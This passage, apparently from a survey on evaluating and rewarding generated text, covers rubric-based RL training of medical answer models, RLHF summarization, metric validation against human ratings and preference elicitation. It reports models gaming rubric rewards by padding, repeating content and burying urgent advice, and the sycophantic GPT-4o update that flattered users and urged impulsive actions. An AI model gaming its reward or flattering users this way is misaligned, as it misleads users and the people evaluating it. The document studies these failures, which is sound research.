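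After training, the model met 42.5% of the criteria that called for including something, up from 27.6%, but its score on criteria that called for avoiding something fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can advise seeing a doctor in almost any medical answer. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The longer answers also contained more false statements, though perhaps not a higher proportion of false statements. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at different stages of training. Answers that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20) but not a higher share of false claims (−0.01). A rule that reports a share, such as FActScore, could miss this change. The panel's instructions tied the factual rating to the number of errors, so an answer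 could lose points on that rating just by being longer. For a patient who acts on everything in an answer, the number of errors is probably the better measure.

Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence about the cause correlational. They trained only one model in each setup and didn't test whether a more balanced rubric would prevent the decline. The trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 on questions from HealthBench, whose doctor-written rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding things. But the model never trained on those rubrics, so their balance can't explain the smaller decline. A direct test would train models on rubrics with different weights or added criteria about what to avoid.

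### A price for unneeded sentences

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried both changes. They trained the same model on the same medical questions, with a different judge, and had GPT-5.4 evaluate the results. Precision is the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which the trained model beat the original.

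| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage of the rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage, plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Coverage, more weight on avoiding things | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| F-score of coverage and precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

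The model trained on coverage wrote almost four times as much as the original. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, it answered, signed off with "Stay well!" and its name, and then started again under a new heading. It did this repeatedly and recommended the same three antihistamines four times. Repetition doesn't lower coverage, and each restart is another chance to mention something on the list.

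The two general criteria required every part of the answer to be needed and every claim to be correct. They address what went wrong, yet the win rate rose only from 3.1% to 4.3%. Two things may explain the small gain. Rubrics in the sample that Mahmoud and colleagues classified had about 26 criteria each. If all criteria had equal weight, each of the two additions would count for 1/28 of the score, and a padded answer could recover that by including one more listed fact. The judge also gives one verdict per criterion on the whole answer, so once one unneeded sentence has caused the criterion to fail, a hundred more don't lower the score further.

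Giving more weight to the criteria about what to avoid addresses the first problem but not the second. It raised the win rate only to 8.5%, so the lopsided weights that Mahmoud and colleagues found are probably not the whole explanation.

The F-score reward makes each extra sentence count. It measures precision as follows:

1. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence, leaving out greetings and headings.
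2. For each criterion that the answer meets, the judge finds the sentences that helped to meet it, and they share one credit equally.
3. Each sentence's credits from all criteria are its total. The sentence counts as necessary if this total reaches a threshold that the judge sets for the answer.
4. The judge checks each sentence for factual errors.
5. Precision = sentences that are both necessary and correct ÷ all sentences.

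Suppose an answer has ten necessary, correct sentences and covers 60% of the rubric. Its F1 is 0.75. Adding ten sentences of padding would cut its precision from 1 to 0.5 and its F1 to 0.55, and more padding would lower it further.

Splitting the credit discourages repetition. If the rubric consists of AARP's four vital facts and each statement is a separate sentence, every sentence in A earns full credit and every sentence in D earns half. With a threshold of 0.6, A's precision is 1 and D's is 0. At 0.5, both are 1. Unlike α-nDCG, this method gives the first mention of a fact no more credit than the second, so both copies pass or fail together.

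Equal splitting also gives repetitive sentences the same credit as sentences that each supply a different part of what a criterion requires. If a criterion requires three symptoms and the answer describes each in its own sentence, each sentence gets a third of a credit. Each sentence would also get a third if the criterion required only one symptom and all three sentences stated it. No threshold can separate these cases within one answer, which could encourage a model to pack several facts into a single sentence.

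Even so, the method seems good at finding sentences that aren't needed to satisfy the rubric. Ryu and colleagues applied it to the 723 sentences in 40 answers, and it labeled 51% of the sentences unnecessary. When they deleted sentences in the order it suggested, coverage hardly fell until 40% were gone. When they instead asked a model directly which sentences were unnecessary and deleted those, coverage fell from the start.

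Coverage was about three points lower with the F1 reward than with the coverage reward. Weighting coverage somewhat more, with a beta of 1.25, made up the difference and still gave a precision of 49.0%. GPT-5.4 also rated the F1-trained model's answers as more complete than the coverage-trained model's, at 5.73 against 5.34 on the 7-point scale, even though they met fewer criteria. Perhaps the coverage-trained model's facts made less of an impression because they were scattered over 9,000 characters.

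The F-score model would not be the better choice for every user. Its answers were still 45% longer than the original model's and less concise. On ResearchQA, a set of questions about research literature, rewarding coverage raised it from 48.3% to 64.4%, while an F-score reward raised it to 58.9%. Someone preparing a literature review might accept the coverage-trained model's padding to get the extra material.

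### Criteria that make up for one another

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) blames the weighted sum, which lets minor criteria make up for a missed essential one. Training makes this worse because a model tends to learn whatever earns points most easily. A reminder to drink water may earn as much as a correct decision about whether someone needs an ambulance, and it is much easier to produce.

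The experiments used Qwen3-4B, another small open model, and scored its answers for coverage and *appropriateness*. Coverage was measured with HealthBench's detailed rubrics, and appropriateness with a separate set of criteria that doctors had agreed on, such as whether the answer makes clear that the person needs emergency care. Training on the sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters. The reply failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

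The one-change test can reveal this incentive before training. On 300 medical cases, naming an additional medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, but rewording an answer changed the reward by about one point, so the deletion had no clear effect.

The proposed remedy sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria, and three of them concern urgent care. An answer that misses one of the three and meets everything else scores 0.9 as a sum. With the three in one group, it scores 0.7, because it loses the whole group. Each group also has a *failure clause*, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. Several alternatives show which part of the remedy matters:

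| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with critical criteria weighted three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

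Limiting length hardly made answers more appropriate, because it doesn't change which content earns points. Reweighting didn't help either, though Yang and colleagues reported gains from training on importance weights. Better weights may therefore improve a model without preventing this decline. Asking the judge for one overall score worked as well as the elaborate groups, so the benefit seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately.

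Even with the best of these rewards, appropriateness ended far below where it started. The reward still sums the groups' scores, so extra material can still raise it, and answers from the model trained on it averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the original model. Putting everything in a single group removes the sum, but then all the answers the model wrote to a question received the same reward about two-thirds of the time. The model can't learn from identical rewards, much as TREC's organizers couldn't use zeros to tell which system was better.

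Imitation did much better than any of these rewards. When the model learned to imitate published answers, each the highest-scoring of six under the rubric, appropriateness rose to 66.3 and coverage was about as high as with the rewritten groups. This may be because the published answers were better than anything this small model could write. But the result also fits the idea that a rubric is safer for choosing among existing answers than as a reward for a model to maximize.

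The effect also varied by subject. Training on the sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not explain the gain in writing.

A third remedy, in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step so that the model can't rely on a fixed template. When the criteria have equal weights, the average score over many random selections equals the score on the full rubric. The method may discourage some tricks, but it can't add a preference that the rubric lacks.

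### What the judges count as worse

All three studies of the damage relied mainly on language models to decide whether answers had become worse. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the panel that preferred the original model had instructions but no rubric for the question. Under those instructions, an answer earned the best mark for conciseness if "every sentence earns its place", and the judges had to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions are themselves a scoring rule, based on the assumption that users dislike padding and would rather learn less than be misled.

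Ryu and colleagues used the same instructions for their main results, then repeated some comparisons with instructions from a 2025 paper by Rezaei and colleagues. All five models below trained on medical questions. Four had F1 rewards that measured precision in different ways, and the fifth had a reward based on a model judge's preference.

| Reward | Win rate, first instructions | Win rate, second instructions |
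|---|---|---|
| F1, with split credit | 68.0% | 84.8% |
| Judge's overall preference | 65.4% | 80.8% |
| F1, judge asked directly about each sentence | 44.0% | 84.6% |
| F1, precision criteria fixed before training | 20.7% | 88.6% |
| F1, precision criteria updated during training | 14.3% | 65.2% |

When the instructions changed, a model that had usually lost to the original usually won, and the model with fixed precision criteria moved from fourth place to first. That model's answers averaged 6,748 characters, so the second set of instructions probably puts less weight on brevity. Ryu and colleagues left the models trained on coverage out of the second test because they had done so badly in the first. The 3.1% win rate is the main evidence that training on coverage made the answers worse overall, and nobody knows how far it would have moved under the second set of instructions.

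Judges can disagree even when their instructions are the same. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two models compare answers without a rubric, and reports how often each preferred the original model to the one trained on the sum, leaving out ties and inconsistent verdicts:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
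| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

On science questions, one judge almost always preferred the trained model and the other almost always preferred the original. A developer can't tell whether training helped the people who ask such questions without knowing which judge's preferences are closer to theirs.

The case for harm is strongest in medicine, where both judges preferred the original model and doctors wrote the criteria for the appropriateness scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied those criteria, and in a separate test it agreed with doctors' verdicts almost as well as doctors agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect). Some of the faults, such as making more false statements or naming the same three drugs four times, hardly depend on a patient's taste.

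### Training on approval

People's votes avoid some of these problems because voters can respond to things that no rubric lists. To train on votes, Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries and built a *reward model*, which predicts which summary a person would choose. It gives each summary a number that works like a Bradley–Terry rating. They then trained the summarizer to raise this number. Even after an adjustment for length, people preferred its summaries to the Reddit posters' own about 65% of the time.

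The assumed user in this case was largely the researchers' idea of a reader. They wanted a summary to serve someone who couldn't see the original post, and they trained the hired raters to judge summaries by that standard. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

Training on votes made the summaries longer, which explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over one that had learned by imitation. The reward model also gave length more weight than the raters did. When someone improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A model trained on predicted votes learns the prediction errors as well as the voters' preferences.

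Heavier training made those mistakes matter more. Stiennon and colleagues found that people's preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell, while the predicted preference went on rising. Eventually the reward model tended to favor the summaries that people liked less. To limit this, the researchers subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

reward = predicted score − k × log(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the original model)

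A larger k lets the model change less, but the penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tried a similar penalty with rubric rewards and found that it restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

Chat services also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Unlike votes, which compare two answers, these record how one user felt about one answer. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after training it partly on such ratings. The company began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were geared too much toward pleasing users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

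OpenAI combines several reward signals, so the effect of each one depends on its weight relative to the others. If the existing signals subtract 0.3 points for a flattering answer and the thumbs ratings add 0.5, flattery raises the total reward when the ratings' weight is more than 0.6 times that of the existing signals. OpenAI believes something like this happened. Its early assessment was that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

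The tests before release didn't reveal the problem. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. But these trials measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they were based on much the same assumptions about what users value as the new reward. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

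Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on the 2020 summarization study, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky. In a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he wrote, "I don't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong." OpenAI says the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because someone who asks whether to quit a job may approve of an encouraging answer immediately and regret following it months later.

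OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account of the same episode, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to let users choose among several default personalities, because one default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users. Long-term satisfaction would reflect the regretted resignation, but it is slow to measure and depends on much besides the answer. A choice of personalities would help people who want different things from a chatbot, but someone who enjoys flattery could still choose the most flattering one.

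## Checking a score against people

Before researchers rely on an automatic scoring rule, they usually compare it with human judgment. People rate a set of texts, researchers score the same texts with the rule, and a high correlation between the two counts as evidence that the rule can stand in for the raters. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) reviews this practice for summarization and lists four decisions it involves: which texts to use, which qualities to ask about, how to collect the ratings, and how to compare them with the scores. Each decision can add assumptions about users to those already in the rule.

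### Ranking systems and ranking answers

The comparison can work at two levels:

- system level: average each system's scores and ratings over all articles, then correlate the averages
- summary level: correlate scores and ratings among the summaries of each article, then average the correlations

A rule can do well at one level and badly at the other. Suppose three systems each summarize three articles. People rate the summaries from 1 to 5, and a rule scores them from 0 to 100:

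| | System X | System Y | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | rating 5, score 40 | rating 3, score 45 | rating 1, score 30 |
| Article 2 | rating 3, score 60 | rating 4, score 30 | rating 2, score 20 |
| Article 3 | rating 4, score 50 | rating 2, score 60 | rating 3, score 40 |
| Average | rating 4, score 50 | rating 3, score 45 | rating 2, score 30 |

Ratings and scores both put the systems in the order X, Y, Z, so Kendall's tau is 1 at the system level. For individual articles, tau is 0.33, 0.33 and −0.33, an average of 0.11. The rule never gives its highest score to the summary people liked best.

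A company could use this rule to choose among the three systems, but a developer could not use it to choose which of one system's summaries to show users. Reinforcement learning also depends on a rule ranking answers to the same question as people would, because methods such as GRPO compare those answers with each other. A high system-level correlation is therefore weak support for using a rule as a reward.

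Easy comparisons can also account for much of a score's high correlation with human judgment. Dai and colleagues cite work led by Daniel Deutsch, which found that papers on the CNN and Daily Mail collection reported an average improvement of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points. Among systems whose scores were that close, ROUGE-1 had almost no correlation with human judgment. It ranked systems correctly when their scores differed by 5 to 10 points, but researchers seldom need help comparing such systems.

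### What SummEval's raters looked for

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, collected one of the best-known sets of ratings. They took summaries of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles by 16 models and had five crowd workers and three experts rate each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

| Quality | What the instructions asked for |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Sentences that build into a well-organized whole |
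| Consistency | Only statements that the article supports |
| Fluency | Sentences without grammatical or formatting errors |
| Relevance | Only important information, with a penalty for redundancy and excess |

The definition of relevance assumes a user who dislikes repetition. A rater who followed it would have to mark down AARP answer D for stating its facts twice, even if the rater liked the repetition. Answer B's facts about volunteers and endorsements might also count as excess.

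The results fit these instructions. Kendall's tau between ROUGE-1 and the experts' relevance ratings was 0.41 at the system level. The share of word pairs that a summary repeats had a tau of −0.46 with the same ratings, so it predicted relevance slightly better than ROUGE-1 did. The instructions may not be the only reason, since the models that repeated themselves may also have been worse at choosing content.

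Asking raters to score coherence assumes that users want continuous prose. Raters gave the collection's bullet-point references an average of 3.26 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance, while they gave the first three sentences of each article 4.16 and 4.14. Dai and colleagues point to an argument that bullet points may be good enough on a news website, regardless of how raters score their coherence. But ROUGE gives its best score to a copy of the reference, which these raters scored lower, on average, than the start of the article.

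A rule can also correlate with a quality it doesn't measure. ROUGE-3 had a tau of 0.71 with consistency, although it doesn't check a summary's facts against the article. Fabbri and colleagues suggest this is because most of the models copied heavily from the articles. The average length of the copied passages had a tau of 0.65 with consistency.

Dai and colleagues describe a one-change test in which Ernst and colleagues deliberately damaged summaries. One change replaced every person's name with a different name, and another put every verb into its dictionary form. Rules that compare a summary with a reference had correlated well with consistency and fluency on SummEval, which hid their failure to detect even these drastic changes.

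### Whose ratings count

SummEval collected ratings of summaries from crowd workers and from three experts who had written about summarization, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. The experts' average ratings were almost uncorrelated with the crowd workers' averages. Fabbri and colleagues used only the experts' ratings to test scoring rules, and one example supports that choice. For a summary containing the phrase "caught on camera camera camera", the experts gave 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency. The crowd workers gave it 2.8 and 3.2, apparently because they mistook the repetition for a factual error.

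The crowd also gave each summary similar ratings on different qualities. The raters may have been careless, or they may have judged each text as a whole, as ordinary readers may also do. Because the correlation between the crowd's ratings and the experts' was near zero, a rule that matched the experts perfectly would be almost no help in predicting how the crowd would rate a summary.

At first the experts agreed with one another less than the crowd workers did, at 0.41 against 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They then looked at one another's scores and reconsidered the ratings that differed most, and agreement rose to 0.71. This procedure corrects careless mistakes, but it can also push someone with an unusual but genuine preference toward the majority.

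Averaging then removes most of the remaining disagreement. Suppose half the raters give answer B a 5 because they want the detail, half give it a 1 because it is too long, and everyone gives A a 3. Both answers average 3. A rule that scores them equally matches the averages exactly, although every rater thinks one is better than the other. (The dispute over which nuggets are vital raised the same difficulty.)

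Dai and colleagues found that the "experts" in most tests of scores against human judgments are people with experience in language technology, not people who need the summaries. Their example is a summary of a medical consultation, which a doctor and a patient need to understand in different ways. The range of texts is also narrow, since most come from the news. In one study they cite, scores from rules that check facts correlated with human judgments at 0.45 to 0.59 for news summaries, but only −0.03 to 0.11 for biomedical texts.

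### Shared topics and shared facts

Researchers can examine which matches produce a score instead of correlating scores with ratings. *Understanding the Extent to which Content Quality Metrics Measure the Information Quality* (Deutsch and Roth, 2021) does this for ROUGE-1 and BERTScore, which matches words by the similarity of their embeddings. In the paper's example, the reference is "Federer beat Nadal yesterday". "Nadal lost to Federer" also says Federer won, while "Federer and Nadal's match was close" doesn't say who won. Both sentences share only the two names with the reference, so both have a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.5.

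Deutsch and Roth used summaries from NIST's 2008 and 2009 tests, in which annotators following the pyramid method had marked phrases that express the same fact. They calculated how much of each score came from matches between such phrases. On the 2008 data, these matches made up an average of 25% of the ROUGE-1 score, even with words paired in the most favorable way, and 15% of the BERTScore.

They also sorted the matches by grammatical type:

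| Matching words | Share of ROUGE-1 | Share of BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Topic words, such as names and other nouns | 70.6% | 57.9% |
| Very common words, such as "the" | 54.6% | 32.4% |
| A verb together with its subject or object | 2.2% | 0.9% |

The types overlap, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Deutsch and Roth count only the last row as shared information, which is strict, because the same fact in a different sentence structure often won't qualify. The figures of 25% and 15% are probably fairer, but even by these figures, both rules mostly detect a shared topic. They serve a user who wants a summary about the right match better than a user who wants to know who won it.

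ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference, had a correlation of 0.59 with pyramid scores, which depend only on shared facts. Summaries with the same facts usually have the same topic words, so counting words works tolerably until someone trains a model to produce those words. A newer rule, QAEval, generates questions from the reference and checks whether the summary answers them. Deutsch and Roth conclude that it captures shared information much better than ROUGE-1 does, but its correlation with pyramid scores was no higher, at 0.57, so a researcher who looked only at correlations would have had no reason to prefer it.

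### Giving people a job to do

Task-based evaluation gives people a job to do with a summary and measures how fast and how accurately they do it, rather than asking for their opinion. In *Text Summarization Evaluation*, President and Dorr (2006) studied people deciding whether a news story was about a particular event, much as someone does when skimming search results.

In their main experiment, 20 students judged stories about 20 events, with 20 stories per event, half of them relevant. Sometimes the students saw the full story and sometimes one of nine short versions of at most 75 characters. President and Dorr compared the students' decisions with those of trained annotators. Six of the ten versions show the pattern:

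| What the students saw | Correct decisions | Seconds per story | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full story | 85.1% | 23.0 | 0.82 |
| Summary by a person | 81.5% | 7.4 | 0.17 |
| Original headline | 78.7% | 6.3 | 0.20 |
| First 75 characters | 74.8% | 6.6 | 0.26 |
| Search words in context | 68.3% | 6.4 | 0.20 |
| Automatic topic labels | 67.5% | 6.5 | 0.13 |

The summaries written by people led to the best decisions of any short version but had the second-lowest ROUGE-1 score. Across all ten versions, ROUGE-1 correlated at 0.65 with the share of correct decisions. The full stories scored high because ROUGE's recall ignores length, and without them the correlation fell to 0.23, which was not statistically significant.

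The annotators' decisions are another assumption, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a story is relevant. President and Dorr therefore proposed a measure that they call Relevance Prediction, which makes each user the judge of what is relevant to them:

Relevance Prediction = stories judged the same way from the summary and from the full text ÷ all stories judged

President and Dorr ran a test with ten people and 60 stories, in which people judged a story's relevance from a human summary or a headline and later from the full story. The first judgments matched the annotators' about equally often, 67.7% of the time with summaries and 67.3% with headlines. They matched the person's own later decision 81.3% of the time with summaries and 76.0% with headlines. Headlines more often led people to reject a story that they later judged relevant. President and Dorr attribute this to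 eye-catching headlines, such as "There he goes again!", that don't reveal what the story is about.

A test of how useful a summary is is also based on an assumption about the user, in this case that they are deciding what to open. A summary could help with that decision and still be no help to someone who wants to read it instead of the story.

### Ratings and success with chatbots

Recent studies have compared models' scores with how well people do when they use a chatbot. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b on 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard benchmark, and then had people answer the questions by chatting with one of the two models. Alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8b. People using GPT-4o outscored those using Llama-3.1-8b by only 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot,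 and by only 5 if they first tried the question themselves.

The correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and the accuracy of people using it was only about 0.45. Chang and colleagues estimate that the correlation would have been at least 0.88 if adding a person made no difference. People sometimes left out information that the benchmark supplies, and sometimes caught the model's mistakes. Both models tested are now old, but newer ones also depend on what users tell them.

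*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study of medical advice, found a similar gap. Models usually did better on benchmark questions than in conversations with people about matching topics, and the two results were largely uncorrelated. Simulated users didn't solve the problem, because they got better results than real users and varied in different ways.

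Satisfaction ratings can miss failure altogether. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) studied AI agents that handle customer service for shops and airlines, with a model playing the customer. Software checked whether the agent had completed the task, for instance by looking at the final state of the database. Three people rated 150 of the conversations, and a model judge's satisfaction scores matched theirs about as well as the three raters matched one another (0.85), which meets the usual standard for a judge.

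But 57.5% of the conversations rated satisfactory had failed, almost exactly the failure rate in the whole sample (57.3%), so the ratings were of no use in judging success. The raters were reading transcripts and had no refund or flight at stake. A real customer might have been just as pleased at the end of the chat, but not after discovering that the booking hadn't changed.

Bodhwani and colleagues got better results from a judge that had access to the customer's goal and the agent's actions. Of the conversations it accepted, 20% had failed, compared with 40% of all those it scored. It also ranked 25 agents in nearly the same order as their success rates, with a correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' success rates were less than 10 points apart, it ranked the worse agent higher 31% of the time. More than half of the pairs among the better agents were that close.

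Asking the actual users avoids the problem of an outside rater, but other things influence their ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people do three tasks with a chatbot after reading a description that matched, exaggerated or understated its ability. The description affected their impression of the chatbot, even after they had used it, though using it may have reduced the effect. The quality of their work depended on the actual model, not on the description.

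People's impressions improved when the chatbot met their expectations and when they grew more confident in working with it. How well they did on the tasks didn't predict the change. But GPT-5 scored their performance with a rubric, and one of the tasks was to invent funny acronyms. Some users' own impressions may have been a better measure than the rubric score of whether they got what they wanted.

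### The case for correlation, and its limit

Task-based tests are expensive, and their results can be inconclusive. President and Dorr collected 8,000 decisions in their main experiment and still found no significant differences in accuracy among the seven automatic methods. A later version took each person three to four hours, and participants complained of being tired and bored. By contrast, anyone can test a new scoring rule on SummEval's existing ratings without hiring raters, and other researchers can repeat the test exactly.

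Correlation also identifies bad rules. It showed that word overlap was almost useless for judging replies in technical support chats and that ROUGE-L hardly tracked coherence on SummEval, with a tau of 0.07. A rule that can't match careful raters on the quality it is meant to measure probably won't serve users who care about that quality. Dai and colleagues would keep correlation as one stage in a series of tests. They would first check that a rule detects gross errors, then compare its scores with existing ratings, then test it on systems of similar quality, and finally see whether it predicts people's choices between pairs of summaries.

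A good correlation with human scores shows different things depending on what the raters were doing. In *PAST-Bench* (2026), a test of personal AI agents, two of the authors scored 48 samples using the same rubric and evidence as the model judge. The judge's score was within 0.25 of their average on 68.8% of samples and within 0.5 on 91.7%. *DRFLOW* (2026), which tests how well research agents predict a person's workflow, reports a correlation of 0.88 between its judge's scores and the average of three annotators' scores on ten tasks.

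These checks are useful for showing whether a judge applies its instructions roughly as a person would. They can't reveal a fault in the instructions, because the people and the judge follow the same ones. If a rubric gave no credit for brevity, careful raters and a good judge would both ignore it and agree on the scores, even if every user wanted shorter answers.

Dai and colleagues recommend first identifying who will read the summaries, what information they need and what decisions they will make with it. These readers can then rate the summaries and use them in their own work. By comparing the ratings with the results of that work, researchers can find disagreements they would miss with either measure alone.

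## Finding out what users want

Raters judge answers according to instructions that designers have usually written without asking users. *Elicitation* means finding out what users value by asking them, offering them choices or observing what they do.

### Surveys of use

In *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?*, ter Hoeve, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2022) surveyed students first because students often study from summaries that someone else wrote. At universities across the Netherlands, 118 students started the survey and 82 finished it. Of these, 78% recalled a recent study task in which they had used a ready-made summary, and most of the rest imagined one. In the end, 61 students described a real summary of a text and 12 described an imagined one.

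The students' needs had little in common with the usual research task, in which a system reduces one news article to a short paragraph. Only 5.5% of the students had a single article to summarize, while 43.8% had a combination of sources. Most were preparing for an exam, and 78% said the summary was meant for people who already knew the subject well. Of the students who recalled a real summary, 71% said it had headings and only 15% said it had running text. When asked how to make the summary ideal, many wanted more tables, figures or examples, and some wanted more on the parts they found difficult.

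Ter Hoeve and colleagues describe summarization research as mostly producing running text and seldom specifying what a summary is for. Scoring rules that count matching words, such as ROUGE, don't measure layout, so a system would not score higher for learning to write the tables these students wanted.

The survey has two weaknesses as a guide to scoring. Fellow students had written 64% of the recalled summaries, so the answers partly describe what students write for each other. Four of the 12 people who imagined a summary wanted one that compared its sources, but at most 5% of the recalled summaries did this. The other weakness is that respondents could choose high coverage without giving anything up for it. About 85% said their summary covered, or should cover, most or all of the material, but they didn't have to say how many more pages they would read to get that coverage. A designer needs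 this information to set beta or a length limit.

### Choice experiments

In a choice experiment, people have to give up one thing to get another. Marketing researchers call the method *conjoint analysis*. According to *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026), people in early versions rated whole product descriptions, and Louviere and Woodworth later had them pick one of several. Health economists use choice experiments to study which treatments patients prefer. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) lists studies of care robots, smart homes and interfaces for generative AI, but notes that many groups studying how people use computers haven't adopted the method.

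To apply it to answers, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Choose the attributes to study, such as the number of essential facts and the length.
2. Write answers in which the attributes vary independently, so that longer answers don't always contain more facts.
3. Show people pairs of answers and record which they choose.
4. Find the values that best explain the choices.

Suppose the result of the last step is:

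utility = 0.6 × essential facts − 0.2 × (words ÷ 100)

The model turns a difference in utility into a probability:

probability of choosing X over Y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(Y's utility − X's utility))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a different scale, except that an answer's rating now comes from its attributes. If X has one more essential fact than Y, the probability depends on how many more words it has:

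| Extra words in X | Difference in utility | People who choose X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.6 | 65% |
| 100 | +0.4 | 60% |
| 300 | 0 | 50% |
| 500 | −0.4 | 40% |

These invented users accept up to 300 extra words for an essential fact, because 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3, measured in hundreds of words. A scoring rule could adopt this rate by giving one point per essential fact and deducting one point per 300 words. TREC's F-score at beta 5 gave a higher score to an answer with one more vital fact even when it was 3,700 characters (about 740 words) longer. Only about 30% of the invented users would choose that answer.

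Rubric weights can come from the same experiment. If a false statement lowers utility by 1.8, the rubric should deduct as much for a false statement as it awards for three essential facts. Only the ratios between values matter for setting weights. If people had chosen more carelessly, the two values might have come out as 0.3 and 0.1. The limit would still be 300 words, but the 60% in the table would fall to 55%.

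*Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports a choice experiment with 957 women at a hospital in Hebei, China. Each woman saw seven pairs of imaginary health chatbots, including one repeated pair, and chose one chatbot or neither from each. The chatbots varied in accuracy, clarity, practical usefulness, subject matter, monthly price and whether they collected the user's questions and answers. Perfect accuracy raised utility by 0.940 compared with a baseline level, and each yuan of monthly price lowered it by 0.095. Dividing 0.940 by 0.095 shows that these women would pay about 9.9 yuan ($1.40) a month for perfect accuracy. They would pay about 11.5 yuan a month for very practical information.

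Wang and colleagues also rank the attributes by importance, with practical usefulness first at 28% of the total and accuracy second at 24%. The ranking appears to understate price. Accuracy, clarity, usefulness and subject matter account for 3.684 of the 3.858 total, which leaves only 0.174. But price lowers utility by 20 × 0.095 = 1.9 between the cheapest and the most expensive chatbot. The calculation seems to have used the effect of a single yuan instead of the full 20-yuan range. Over the range that the women saw, price mattered more than any other attribute. The same mistake is easy to make with rubric weights, because a weight of 0.2 per word has a hundred times the effect of 0.2 per hundred words.

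The women also chose between descriptions of chatbots rather than between the chatbots themselves. A description can include the fact that a chatbot is 90% accurate, but a user can't see this in a reply. Having people compare pairs of real answers is a more realistic way to measure their preferences about length and layout, which they notice, than about errors, which they often miss.

The formula also assumes that every additional fact or word has the same effect as the one before. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that assuming linear preferences when they aren't linear can lead to wrong conclusions about how items rank and how much each criterion matters. Its algorithm assumes only that an improvement on one criterion never makes the overall judgment worse. Even this is too strict for length, since an answer can be too short or too long. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated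 Responses to Patient Messages*, satisfaction rose with length among clinicians' replies, which averaged 254 characters, but not among AI replies, which averaged 1,471. Extra words may help a very short reply and do little for a long one, although the two sets of replies also differed in other ways.

### Choosing what to read next

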